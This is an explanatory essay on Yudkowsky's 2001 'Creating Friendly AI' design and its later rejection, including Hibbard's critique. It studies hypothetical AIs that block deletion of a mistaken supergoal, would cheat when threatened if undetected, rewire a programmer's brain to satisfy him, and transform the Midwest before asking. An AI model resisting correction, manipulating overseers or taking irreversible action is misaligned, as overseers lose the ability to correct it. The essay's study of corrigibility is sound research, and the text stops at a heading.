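# Programmer intent as the source of an AI's goals: the 2001 Friendly AI design and its later rejection

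## The problem in 2001: an AI that defends a mistaken goal

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a near-book-length design for an artificial intelligence that would stay benevolent as it grew far more capable than the people who built it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 15 June 2001. Programmers will make mistakes when they write an AI's goals, and an AI that pursues a goal has, on the face of it, a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, including the people who wrote it badly. Yudkowsky's central proposal was an AI that would treat its written goals as fallible evidence of what the programmers had meant, and so would want the mistakes corrected. He and his colleagues later gave up the design.

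In September 2000, Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Institute, set out to write a small offshoot of a longer paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI". He released a draft for comment on 18 April 2001 with the announcement *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). By then the offshoot was 740 kilobytes long, and the rest of the parent paper was 360. He addressed the draft to "the academic and futurist communities", and asked the same two groups for comments in the finished version, whose title is usually shortened to CFAI. CFAI also served a practical purpose for the Institute as the background to a set of guidelines for AI developers. The Institute was running its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other projects to adopt the ideas.

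Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, meaning an AI built to understand, rewrite and repeatedly improve itself. It would have full access to its own source code. At first it might only flip bits of that code blindly, but once mature it could alter any byte of memory it could see. Yudkowsky planned on the assumption that it would become superintelligent within weeks or hours, which he thought was both the most likely course and the prudent one to assume. It would then have nanotechnology and, potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. He hoped it would serve as a "Transition Guide", developing such technologies safely and seeing humanity through to whatever came next.

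He chose his assumptions as a careful bridge engineer would, planning for ten times the expected traffic and a road full of fifteen-ton trucks, rather than as a careful forecaster of toll revenue would, by halving the expected traffic. By this standard, the designer of a Friendly AI should assume that the AI could hide its thoughts, that it understands its own goal system and can change it at will, that nobody will get the chance to unplug a faulty first version, and that the programmers make fundamental philosophical errors. Serious errors are then nearly certain, but the first version to pass human level must contain none that are beyond recovery. Once an AI is that powerful, recovery needs its cooperation.

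### Supergoals, subgoals and Friendliness

CFAI describes a mind with goals as one that has a picture of how the world is and another of how it should be, and chooses actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. A supergoal is something the mind wants for its own sake. A subgoal is something it wants only because the mind expects it to lead to a supergoal, as a commuter wants to get into the car in order to drive to work.

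A subgoal gets all its value from the supergoals the AI predicts it will serve. In one of Yudkowsky's worked examples, an AI rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing it at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. Event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, so it gets 83 per cent of A's worth, or 12.29. If the AI later lowers its rating of A to 19, A's worth falls to 10.06 and E's value automatically falls to 8.35. Yudkowsky noted that an AI with unlimited computing power could do without subgoals and score every possible action directly by how well it was expected to serve the supergoals.

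Actions thus depend on beliefs as much as on desires. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. If it learns about water, it will act differently, even though it still wants a wet sponge.

Yudkowsky informally defines Friendliness as the actions and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent. It is the sole top-level supergoal in his design. Even self-improvement is a subgoal, worth pursuing because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. The rest of the design depends on distinguishing Friendliness, which is whatever the AI's supergoals ought to contain, from the approximation that the programmers have managed to put there. CFAI uses "volition-based Friendliness" as a working approximation, which means causing no involuntary pain, death or alteration, trying to do something about them where they occur, and trying to fulfil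 the requests of sentient beings.

Yudkowsky considered that wording a small part of the job. He distinguished three problems. *Content* is building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is building one that can learn Friendliness, and *structure* is building one that wants to learn it. Content and acquisition resemble ordinary AI problems about using and improving knowledge. He thought structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that it mattered most because it determined what happened to mistakes in the content. An AI that could learn and wanted to would correct them, but one that could learn and didn't want to would leave them in place, however intelligent it became.

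### Why the AI refuses the correction

People who asked Yudkowsky about self-modifying AI tended to worry about the opposite problem, that it would discard its good goals. Something somewhat similar had happened with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat responded by protecting a small part of the code from modification by the rest of the program.

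Yudkowsky expected that remedy to work only in the early stages of an AI, and he relied on a different protection in the long run. An AI judges a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by whether the predicted result fulfils the goals it has now. Gandhi could have turned himself into an evil man, but he did not because he cared about people, and people would have been hurt. A Friendly AI with full access to its goal system would leave it Friendly for the same reason.

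But this argument doesn't depend on the goals being good. CFAI gives the example of an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and regards them as correct by definition. The programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI compares two futures.

| | The AI blocks the deletion | The AI allows the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Supergoals of the future AI | G1, G2, G3 | G1, G2 |
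| What the future AI works to bring about | G1, G2, G3 | G1, G2 |
| Current supergoals fulfilled | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The AI blocks the deletion because, as the bottom row shows, blocking it fulfils three of the goals the AI holds when it chooses, while allowing it fulfils only two. The future AI in the right-hand column would find nothing missing, since it fulfils both of its own goals. But the present AI makes the choice, and it still has G3 as a goal.

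The AI refuses for the sake of G3, not out of fear, pride or a wish to survive. Yudkowsky argued elsewhere in CFAI that selfishness is a product of evolution and does not arise in a machine by itself. Nor would it help much if the programmers offered a corrected version of G3 instead of just deleting it. Unless the new goal happened to bring about what the old one demanded, only two of the three original goals would be achieved.

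The calculation is rough because it gives every goal the same weight, assumes that an AI will achieve any goal it keeps, and leaves out what the AI might lose by resisting. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that the conclusion can fail. If someone credibly threatens to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals, giving in may serve its current goals better than being destroyed. He added that an AI would do better still by cheating if it thought it could get away with it, and he presented the case as a theoretical exception that nobody should rely on. An AI of this kind would therefore yield only while it was under pressure.

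The same AI will give up a subgoal without resistance. Suppose it pursues S1 because it believes S1 leads to G1, and then learns that it doesn't. The AI evaluates S1 using the new information, so it no longer sees any value in S1 and has no reason to protect it.

A reflective AI, one that can reason about its own goals, will even approve of this in advance. Dropping S1 for no reason while it still looks useful would be a loss, but the AI can consider a rule to drop S1 if evidence against it arrives. It expects such evidence to arrive if and only if S1 really is useless, so it endorses the rule as a way to serve G1. For the same reason, it doesn't want to shield S1 from the evidence. If it gives S1 a 90 per cent chance of leading to G1, it could change that figure to 100 in its own memory, but it would then put more effort into S1 and serve G1 less well.

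The AI therefore accepts correction of its subgoals but not of its supergoals, although it applies one rule to both. A subgoal can be mistaken because it is supposed to serve a supergoal and may fail to. A supergoal that is correct by definition has no further standard to fail. When a programmer says that G3 was an error, the AI learns a fact about programmers, which has no bearing on whether G3 is worth having. Yudkowsky saw that if supergoals could also be wrong about something, the reasoning that makes the AI willingly give up S1 might make it give up G3.

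Yudkowsky ruled out overpowering the AI. A seed AI rewrites itself repeatedly, and a feature survives the rewriting only if the AI can justify it by its current goals. An AI that did not want corrections would treat code that forced it to accept them as a fault to remove. The programmers would then need a second inhibition to protect the first and a third to protect the second, until every gain in the AI's intelligence became a danger. Yudkowsky called this "the Adversarial Swamp". He also rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI improved.

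A primitive program doesn't raise this difficulty, because it cannot stop its makers from editing its goals. According to a summary of CFAI on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, the difficulty begins when an AI can resist changes to its supergoals, or can form the idea that protecting them from all change would best fulfil them.

### Four conversations with a programmer

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in four short dialogues under the heading "Why Structure Matters". Each starts with a programmer telling an AI to love its mommy and daddy, which the AI takes to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The AI's design changes from one dialogue to the next.

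The AI in the opening dialogue has a goal that is correct by definition. When the programmer protests and tries to revise the goal system, the AI replies that a revision would make the universe much less likely to end up as copies of him. This is the same calculation as with G3. He says that this is not what he meant by "love". The AI answers "So what?" and sets to work. It does not dispute his account of what he meant, and understanding the word better would not have helped. Nothing links its goal to the programmer's intention, which it treats as just another fact about the world.

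The natural way to supply this link is to add a goal above the existing one, which Yudkowsky called a "meta-supergoal" patch. When the programmer tells the AI that its goal system should be different, the AI concludes that its real supergoal must be to maximise his satisfaction with the goal system, and that loving mommy and daddy was only a subgoal. It drops its plan to turn the universe into copies of him, since that would be a foolish way to satisfy him. The programmer says this sounds about right, but the AI then proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and convert whole galaxies into brain matter that is satisfied with AI.

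The programmer reasonably objects that the things he is satisfied with matter, not his satisfaction itself. The AI understands why he is unhappy with the way things are going, but tells him that he will soon be completely satisfied with that as well.

The patched AI did accept a correction, but its new top goal is as fixed as the old one was, and it has no more reason to listen when the programmer tries to correct that goal. It treats his complaint as more dissatisfaction to remove by rewiring him. Changing its goals as he asks would please him somewhat, but rewiring him would please him far more, and its goal is to maximise his satisfaction. Yudkowsky used the word *wireheading* for failures in which a mind changes the indicator of success and neglects the thing indicated. The term comes from science fiction about people who wire electrodes to their own pleasure centres. A programmer's approval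 is ordinarily a good indicator that the AI has the right goals, but the patch made approval itself the goal, and the AI had no way to represent what the approval had been about. Yudkowsky thought that a goal of simply letting the programmers make alterations would fail in much the same way.

For the next dialogue he rebuilt the whole goal system on what he called causal validity semantics, the deepest of the three layers of his eventual design. This AI knows that its code and actions should result from what a sane version of the programmer wants. It gives weight to the programmer's statements because he is usually a good approximation to an ideal judge, but his saying something doesn't make it right. If the programmer has changed his mind, he has probably learned something, so his newer statement is more likely to be correct. The AI agrees to revise its goals and apologises for having transformed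 the American Midwest during the conversation.

This AI has the link that the "So what?" machine lacked, does not confuse the programmer's intention with his contentment, and accepts correction as it should. It fails because it acts on its first reading of the instruction and doesn't doubt that reading until later. Willingness to be corrected is very useful when mistakes can be undone, but it can't undo what happened to the Midwest. Under Yudkowsky's engineering assumptions, even one mistake of that size would be unacceptable.

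In the final dialogue, the AI pauses before acting. Yudkowsky has given it a firmer sense that its goals describe something outside itself, which it could be wrong about. He has added ethical injunctions, rules that it should not break even when breaking them looks justified, because an apparent justification is more likely to be an error. The AI has also been through several "wisdom tournaments", exercises in which it works out how it would have decided with less knowledge or damaged reasoning. It still thinks its goal is *probably* to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, but it remembers that it has got goals wrong before. Waiting ten seconds would do little harm if it is right, and obliterating the Midwest would do a lot of harm if it is wrong, so it asks the programmer first. He is horrified. The AI is relieved that it checked, strengthens the habit that made it check, and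 asks him what he did mean.

Its reasoning amounts to a comparison of expected losses, though the dialogue gives no numbers. Let p be the probability that the AI has misread the instruction, L the loss if it acts on a misreading, and c the loss from stopping to ask. If the answer is likely to settle the question, asking is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than c. With the Midwest at stake, L is enormous and c is a ten-second delay, so even a small doubt justifies asking. The AI in the opening dialogue doesn't make this comparison, because p is zero for an AI whose goal is correct by definition.

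Yudkowsky wrote both sides of these conversations to make an argument, and no program produced any of the replies. The first two are stronger arguments because each failure follows from the stated goal by steps that a reader can check. The happy ending relies more on assumption. The last AI pauses because it already has a fair idea of how bad a mistake would be; it is "pretty sure" that the programmer is touchy about that sort of thing. It learned that estimate of L from the same fallible source as the rest of its knowledge about what people value. An AI that had misjudged the value of the Midwest as badly as it misread the word "love" might have seen no reason to spend ten seconds on the question.

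### The requirement the design set itself

Any competent goal system corrects some of its own errors without special design. It drops bad subgoals as the AI's knowledge improves. A seed AI will also find and rewrite faulty code, at least where the fault does not affect what the AI takes its own function to be. Yudkowsky required what he called a structurally Friendly goal system to also overcome errors in the content of the supergoals, the structure of the goal system, and the philosophy underlying both.

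When an AI is told to love mommy and daddy and takes this as an order to make copies, the error is one of content. The satisfaction patch is an error of structure, because no rewording could have fixed an AI whose top goal was a measurement taken from a human being. An error of philosophy is harder to illustrate because the people making it cannot see it. Yudkowsky imagined that a later researcher might write a document called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and an utterly different philosophy that in hindsight would have been the right approach all along. The "truly perfect" Friendly AI he aimed for could redesign itself along the lines of that later document, and would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

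If a design met this standard, it would matter very little who built the AI. The programmers' only real decision would be whether to make the AI Friendly, and any team that chose to would end up with the same result, "not a Friendly AI, but *the* Friendly AI". Yudkowsky treated complete convergence as an ideal and was prepared to settle for a sufficient degree of it. He did not think convergence would happen automatically. He allowed that a Friendly AI would probably need some correct Friendliness content before it could find the rest, just as a seed AI needs enough working code to reason about improving its code.

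## Repairing the whole design by its makers' intentions

CFAI's design for meeting this requirement has three layers. In the first, external reference semantics, the AI treats its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, and treats what the programmers type as evidence about it. The second, shaper/anchor semantics, adds a model of the shapers, which are the causes of the programmers' moral judgements. These two layers let an AI correct its goals, but there may also be a mistake in the goal system itself. Yudkowsky noted that an AI with only external reference semantics can turn a programmer's statement into new goal content but has no explicit way to turn a statement into new code or a new architecture. Such an AI could know everything its programmers would ever say and still be unable to represent what was wrong with its goal system.

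Causal validity semantics, the third layer, extends the AI's doubt to its whole design. The AI recognizes that people made its code, its architecture and its way of reasoning about goals for a purpose, and may have made them badly. It repairs them where they depart from that purpose. Yudkowsky meant this layer to contain the other two and to supply the "reason why the AI cares". An AI can't have this layer until it knows that it has source code and where the code came from. It needs the layer by the time it can imagine that its programmers were wrong about nearly everything.

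### Errors as extraneous causes

Yudkowsky began by describing an AI purely as a physical event with a history. The history runs from the Big Bang through stars, planets and evolution to creatures that represent the world and try to change it. Some of these creatures think of building a Friendly AI. Their shared psychology and their upbringing give them personal philosophies, which lead to design decisions and then to keystrokes. The keystrokes fix the AI's initial state, from which its later states follow. Nothing in this physical description counts as an error.

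The AI can recognize errors when it views a chain of events as a plan. Suppose it plans to type "friendly". It types "f" and "r", and then something unplanned inserts a "q". The AI might check whether "frqendly" is better. If it has no concrete reason to think so, it deletes the "q" and types the rest, which gives the same result as if nothing had interrupted it. Yudkowsky called the source of the "q" an extraneous cause.

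He applied the same idea to the making of the AI. Typing errors, bugs and stray particles that flip bits in memory are all extraneous causes. He also counted errors in the programmer's reasoning, where she writes exactly the code she meant to write but the design doesn't behave as she pictured. A bad design is much harder to repair than a typing error, because the AI has to work out what she pictured, and she may not have pictured anything definite.

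A young AI would learn the idea from typing errors. The programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that her finger slipped. If the AI understands her, it can model her intention as the cause of one sentence and the slip as the cause of the other. Later she would show it mistakes in her thinking, starting with decisions she based on plainly false beliefs about the physical world. Eventually the AI must learn that her ideas are valid because she reasons by valid rules, not simply because they are hers. Yudkowsky warned that skipping this step would produce an AI that rewires its programmer's brain to make her satisfied.

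### An AI that doubts its programmers

A young AI believes its programmers are reliable because they told it so. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers really are reliable. If they give 100 statements a 95 per cent chance each, and 95 of them turn out to be correct, the AI was right to believe them. But the circularity limits how far the AI can trust them. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature and concludes there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that evolved biases have inflated all its programmers' claims of confidence. Nothing they say can then raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent.

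That small doubt does little damage, but a deliberate lie about something basic to the goal system could do a great deal. People who lied about the AI's purpose might also have lied about how to detect lies, and about their own honesty. The hypothesis that they lied could therefore discredit almost everything the AI had learned about its purpose. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis. The programmers can't end it with more assurances, because the AI would have the same reason to doubt those.

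The AI would break with its programmers only if it concluded that they were so wrong about its purpose that it would do better to search for the right one alone. Yudkowsky's defence was the rule of derivative validity, which he thought people already follow by intuition: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The AI is an effect of its programmers and, through them, of human moral thinking in general. If all of that thinking is worthless, so is the AI's idea that it has a purpose at all, and the AI has no grounds for adopting a different purpose.

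Under this rule, an AI that wants to draw its morality from a source outside humanity must explain where that source comes from. Yudkowsky did not present the rule as a proof that an AI should serve people, or as something that would persuade an arbitrary mind. He thought an objective morality might have existed before any human being, and he wanted the AI to be able to handle that possibility.

The rule also gives some protection against stray faults. An AI that regards its goals as correct by definition will defend even a supergoal that a flipped bit has altered. An AI with causal validity semantics would keep the altered supergoal only if it judged a flipped bit to be a valid source of goals, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it would. This protection depends heavily on his assumption that a Friendly AI has no tendency to rationalise or to judge itself leniently, because a fault in the AI's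 judgement of causes could lead it to approve other faults.

### A layer that the AI could discard

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could redesign itself according to a better theory than his own, and he proposed causal validity semantics to make this possible. The AI aims to be what a "normative" human would have built, roughly a human who reasoned without mistakes. If its programmers are suddenly appalled by what they have made, it should understand that something has gone deeply wrong, even if it can't tell what from its present goals. The programmers might even decide that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, in which case the AI would ideally agree and rewrite itself without it.

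This is consistent. The AI has the layer because its makers intended it to have one that worked. If better reasoning would have led them to leave it out, then the layer is itself the product of an extraneous cause, like the "q" in "frqendly". The AI uses the layer one last time to reach that conclusion, then switches to the new design. From then on, its ability to correct mistakes depends on the new design, so if the programmers' regret was mistaken, the error could be much more serious than one in an ordinary instruction.

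The layer also covers questions that the AI's goals and its model of the shapers don't settle. In those cases, the AI makes the decision that its programmers would make, or that a normative human would ask for. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to reach a point, which he called the Bayesian Boundary, where it could predict anything its programmers might say, so their actual words would tell it almost nothing new. He thought the AI would still follow an instruction they would have given, provided they would have given it for valid reasons. The AI could then correct itself without being told to, but it would also be the judge of which reasons are valid.

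### The missing first cause

CFAI describes the rule of derivative validity as enormously powerful and fundamentally flawed. If every valid effect needs a valid cause, the chain of valid causes can have no beginning. But shortly after the Big Bang, nothing existed that could be valid or invalid in this sense, and by the time humans existed, something did. At some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect, which the rule forbids. Yudkowsky considered whether evolved minds might match some timeless valid pattern, but then something would have to make that pattern valid.

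He answered that the rule cannot coherently abolish everything. If nothing is desirable, applying the rule isn't desirable either, and the AI has no reason to go on using it. What it should do then depends on whether an objective morality exists. If the AI knew of one, the chain would have a proper starting point. If one were merely possible, the AI would know nothing specific about it and would for the time being behave much as it would have anyway. If one were impossible, the rule would need an exception or a limit. The AI might accept that invalid causes did once produce valid effects, or it might use the rule only to correct errors it could definitely identify. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part", but he took comfort that his choice would be a product of his own philosophy, and so the AI could correct it.

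In the absence of a first cause, a process he called renormalization stabilises the AI by having the system as a whole judge its components and its own past. The AI begins with the principles it has, uses them to examine one another and the events that produced them, and removes whatever fails.

A goal that is correct by definition also passes when judged by its own standard, so Yudkowsky had to explain why renormalization is any better. He distinguished circular logic from circular dependency. In circular logic, an arbitrary item justifies itself, and its opposite could have done so equally well. In a circular dependency, many principles support one another and none justifies itself. If someone slips an arbitrary command into the system, the other principles don't support it, and it can't change the deeper ones so that they do. Yudkowsky added that human philosophers work the same way, correcting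 identifiable mistakes by the standards they happen to have, and have not found a better method.

This is a reasonable answer to an isolated error in a mostly sound system. It's much weaker when a whole set of principles is wrong, because they might support one another just as well as correct ones would. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, conceding that if the AI lost its entire Friendly philosophy, a stored record of what its programmers had said and typed would not be enough to restore it. He hoped that the AI would then stop wanting anything and shut down in an orderly way, because the programmers had prepared for this. He described his conclusions about renormalization as recent and very tentative, and expected them to be more reliable after a year or two of use.

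### What the repairs should converge on

An AI that judges itself by its makers' intentions might end up with its makers' opinions. Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness was supposed to prevent this. He divided a human being into three layers. The panhuman layer contains the complex adaptations that at least 99 per cent of people share. The Gaussian layer contains quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion. The personality layer contains an individual's beliefs, memories and ideas. An AI starts by learning from particular programmers, but it should end up basing its moral reasoning on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and taking nothing from the programmers' personalities.

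To combine the values of different people, Yudkowsky pictured each preference as a cloud of outcomes that satisfy it to varying degrees, and then overlaid everyone's clouds. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out because each is centred on a different person. Altruistic preferences have much the same centre, so they reinforce one another, as light waves do in a laser. He called the result "programmer-independent normative altruism".

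Yudkowsky defended its fairness with the example of two children sharing a candy bar. One child wants all of it and the other wants half each. Giving the first child three-quarters would split the difference between their claims, but it wouldn't be fair. He concluded that the deepest standard of fairness should come from a majority of humanity, not from a compromise with every demand. If 95 per cent of people accept equal shares and the other 5 per cent each want the whole Solar System, the demands of the 5 per cent do not affect the outcome.

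The laser is an analogy, and CFAI contains no measurements of how human preferences would add up. When a reader later asked for evidence of shared moral characteristics, Yudkowsky referred him to an argument by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. Their argument supports the existence of shared mental machinery, but it doesn't establish that the preferences this machinery produces, added up over everyone, would favour altruism.

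Yudkowsky hoped that any team following the design would arrive at exactly the same AI, but he also set out what would be "sufficient" convergence:

- The result must be at least as determinate as ordinary human intuition. He guessed that 95 per cent of people or more would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.
- It must be at least as good as what any living person would produce, or any person who had been copied into a computer and had improved himself to superintelligence. If it isn't plainly that good, the remaining difference in risk must be small beside the risk of a planetary disaster from some other cause, such as biological warfare or an unFriendly AI.
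- Whatever remains undetermined must matter so little to any individual, compared with what everyone gains, that nobody has much reason to fight over it. It would also be enough if nobody could predict how the undetermined part would turn out.

### The posts of June 2002

A year after CFAI appeared, a reader named Anand sent questions about it to the SL4 mailing list. In his reply of 17 June, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that people mistook the problem he was trying to solve. They expected to learn how to stop AIs from turning on their makers, but he had mainly wanted to make it irrelevant who the makers were. He now stated the core of the design as one instruction: "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built."

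Yudkowsky gave two moral reasons for wanting this. First, a seed AI's effects may never end, so if the outcome depends on the programmers' characters, any flaw in them puts the whole future at risk. Second, a small team is acting on behalf of humanity, so building its own morals into the AI would amount to theft. He concluded that programmers should follow only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing a different team follow, a rule he called the Law of Programmer Symmetry.

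The same post describes how an AI might work back from its programmers to humanity. At first, the AI takes "normative" to mean whatever the programmers call normative. It then models the causes of their statements. Most of these causes are specific to the individual, but some are common to everyone, perhaps including an emotion that makes helping others a joy. The AI can consider what a programmer would believe if this emotion were as strong as possible. If the programmers recognise the resulting philosophy as a better and more altruistic version of their own, the AI tentatively moves one step back along the causal chain. It now regards what the programmers said as moral because it was altruistic, whereas before it was interested in altruism because altruism played a part in what they said.

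The AI could go on to ask whether altruism itself might have evolved better. Eventually the programmers would acknowledge that its judgement of what is normative had become better than theirs, and they would let it go ahead. Until then, the check on each step is their approval, so an error they share with the AI could pass every time.

On 23 June, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, added an example that he thought should have been in CFAI from the start. It is an imagined conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen about the dialogues in "Why Structure Matters", in which AIs horrify the people who built them. The programmer tells Aileen that such horror is a sign, though not an infallible one, of a mistake in the design. Selfish programmers might build an AI that grew wiser than they were and became altruistic, and they would be horrified to learn that they would not be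 kings of the world. These programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas the programmers in "Why Structure Matters" would still think the AI was wrong.

Until she is well beyond human intelligence, Aileen should presume that horrified programmers are right, even when that seems structurally impossible, and she should keep doing so a little longer than she thinks necessary. When she asks what justifies this bias, the programmer replies that if she wrongly defers to the programmers, the error can probably be corrected later, but if she wrongly defies them, it can't.

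The post's argument can be written as an inequality, though the post itself gives no numbers. Let q be the probability that the programmers are wrong, R the loss from going along with them if they are wrong, and N the loss from defying them if they are right. Aileen should go along with them whenever q × R is less than (1 − q) × N. If N is more than 99 times R, she should do so even when she is 99 per cent sure that they are wrong.

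Aileen then objects that the AIs in the dialogues reached their mistakes by steps that seemed to follow inevitably from the foundations of their reasoning. She can memorise the programmer's advice, but in the same situation her own foundations would override it and she would think she was right. She is willing to help design safeguards beforehand, but she can't guarantee that she would act correctly when the time came unless she distorted her basic rules of reasoning to give the advice priority.

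The programmer first suggests that Aileen keep some doubt about every statement, since the world might have been created five minutes ago complete with false memories. Aileen finds that this helps only slightly, because it gives her as much reason to doubt the programmers as to doubt herself. He then points out that all her reasoning depends on the programmers' intentions, and that this is why the two errors are not equally serious. If she really could prove them wrong on some point, she could probably still prove it after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this and concludes that if the programmers start to contradict their own earlier advice on how to recognise mistakes, just to get her to agree, they are more likely to be wrong, and agreeing is more likely to be the error that can't be undone.

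The programmer's answer works only if Aileen can still see the mistake after she cooperates. But he has also told her that if her programmers are horrified, they probably need to alter the foundations of her system, and that alteration might remove this ability. The argument also depends on the values of R and N. An AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of its programmer would regard losing that goal as the permanent disaster, so by the same inequality it would resist. Aileen can use the argument because she already gives roughly the right weight to each outcome, and she accepts it partly because Yudkowsky wrote her side of the dialogue.

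He warned that a team whose AI actually talked like this would be in serious trouble, because the AI would be very capable but still missing basic ideas about Friendliness. The programmers were supposed to find such gaps earlier. They could run a copy of the AI on secure hardware, test it until it failed, and then teach it what it had needed to recognise and avoid the failure.

Anand had also asked what knowledge Yudkowsky still lacked to put the design into practice. Yudkowsky replied that he had already fixed every such gap he knew of, and that he felt "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable". He argued that anything he could imagine going wrong with it should also look wrong to the AI, because the AI would have a model of him as a fallible programmer. He conceded that enough simultaneous, coordinated errors would break any physical system. He had been ready to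 make the same claim when he invented causal validity semantics in 2000 and when he published CFAI in 2001, and he considered two years a fairly good record by his own standards. But no one had yet built an AI on the design, so the record meant only that he had not thought of an objection in that time.

### Hibbard's criticism

The Institute's guidelines turned CFAI into a list of recommendations. The fifth, on causal validity, required an AI to model the process that had led to its creation and to judge which factors in that process were valid. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist with a rival proposal for safe AI, criticised the guidelines in May 2003. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) objected that the fifth recommendation did not define "programmers' intentions", and that others left "valid", "good" and "mistaken" just as vague. A wealthy organisation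 could define these terms to suit itself. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power.

Hibbard also pointed out that only a superintelligence could apply the full definition of Friendliness, since it would have to know most people well enough to separate the layers of their minds. He found no rigorous standard for the values that would guide the AI's learning before it became superintelligent.

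The next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) conceded the point about definitions: "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He wrote that a finished theory would have to rest entirely on things that physically exist, sensory information that reaches the AI, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed it was alarming that he didn't yet have one. He rejected Hibbard's political conclusion because he thought that people who got the definitions wrong would destroy the world by accident before they could profit from it. He did not think a young AI should act in the world at all while it was still learning. If it had to, he thought it might as well do what the programmer told it, perhaps with a veto of its own. He accepted that the theory was unfinished until someone had specified how to teach the AI.

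This was a large concession, because Yudkowsky had called the design structurally inescapable less than a year before. An AI can repair departures from its makers' intentions only if it can work out what counts as an intention and what counts as a departure. He had described in ordinary language what the AI should conclude, but he had not yet worked out how it would compute that conclusion.

Hibbard's rejoinder (2003), under the same subject line, discussed the fifth recommendation in more detail. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent mind will model the world, including the events that led to its own creation, and will make value judgements about those events. A mind that doesn't do this, in his view, lacks intelligence rather than safety. He thought safety depended on the values the AI uses to make these judgements, and he proposed starting with simple measures of human happiness.

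Hibbard was right that an accurate history of the AI's origins guarantees very little. The AI that answered "So what?" could have had a perfect model of why its programmer said "love". But his objection refutes only one of the recommendation's two parts. Causal validity semantics also requires the AI to treat its makers' intentions as the standard for its own repair, and intelligence alone doesn't make it do so. Hibbard's own starting point also has problems, since making people happy is close to the goal of satisfaction that led another AI in the dialogues to plan brain surgery.

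According to Hibbard's summary of the debate, a defender of the guidelines argued that they were about minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from values. This is close to the gap that Yudkowsky had found in the rule of derivative validity. Hibbard (2003) applied his point to learning in a post of 26 May, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that an AI can't understand a goal like universal altruism until it has connected the words to a great deal of experience, and that it can't learn from experience without some values to guide it.

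Hibbard returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), after the Institute had published a new theory based on humanity's collective wishes. He welcomed its removal of the undefined terms "valid", "good" and "mistaken". But he thought the theory still left a mature superintelligence to discover the right values and did not specify which values would guide the machine until then.

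## How the proposal was withdrawn

In June 2002, Yudkowsky still believed his design would survive any error he could think of. Two years later he wrote that his first theory of Friendly AI had been "not even close" to right, and he eventually called all of CFAI obsolete. The evidence for how his view changed comes from mailing-list posts, a paper on a narrower question, a homepage notice and some blog comments.

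Yudkowsky changed his mind about several things at different times, and the changes are easy to confuse. Before he wrote CFAI, he stopped relying on a superintelligence to discover an objective morality. In 2003 and 2004 he replaced CFAI's account of what Friendliness contains. He also gave up the structure that tied an AI's goals to what its programmers had meant, and his writings document this change least well.

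### The hope of an objective morality

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he had made what he called a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked. He had concluded that to make a Friendly AI he needed only to build a powerful self-improving optimization process, a system that steers the world towards particular outcomes, and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty. He turned twenty in September 1999, a year before he began writing CFAI.

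On LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky later founded, a reader summarised the old argument when answering a question from another reader, Tiiba. According to this argument, if moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover it. If it doesn't, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than this one. Either way, one should build the AI and not worry about the ethics.

The same reader explained what was wrong with the first half of this argument. The reader compared a superintelligence that maximises value with an identical one that has a gnome at the start of its decision procedure, who changes every goal of maximising value into one of minimising it. The machine with the gnome could know just as much about morality and would do the opposite. So even if there are moral facts, an intelligent machine need not act on them. This is the reader's reconstruction, and the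 reader dates the change to the early 2000s, less precisely than Yudkowsky does.

CFAI already assumes this conclusion. Yudkowsky would have had little reason to design a goal system if he had expected any superintelligence to find the right goals unaided and pursue them. Giving up that expectation led him to CFAI, so it can't count as a rejection of CFAI.

He gave up the idea of an objective morality gradually. In CFAI he treated it as a real possibility that the AI should be able to handle. By 2004 he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory for people to find, but he still allowed for one. He argued that if some chain of moral reasoning is so evident that every open-minded person who heard it would have to accept it, then an AI that works out what people would think after further reflection will arrive at it too.

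### Late 2002: "I'm not ready"

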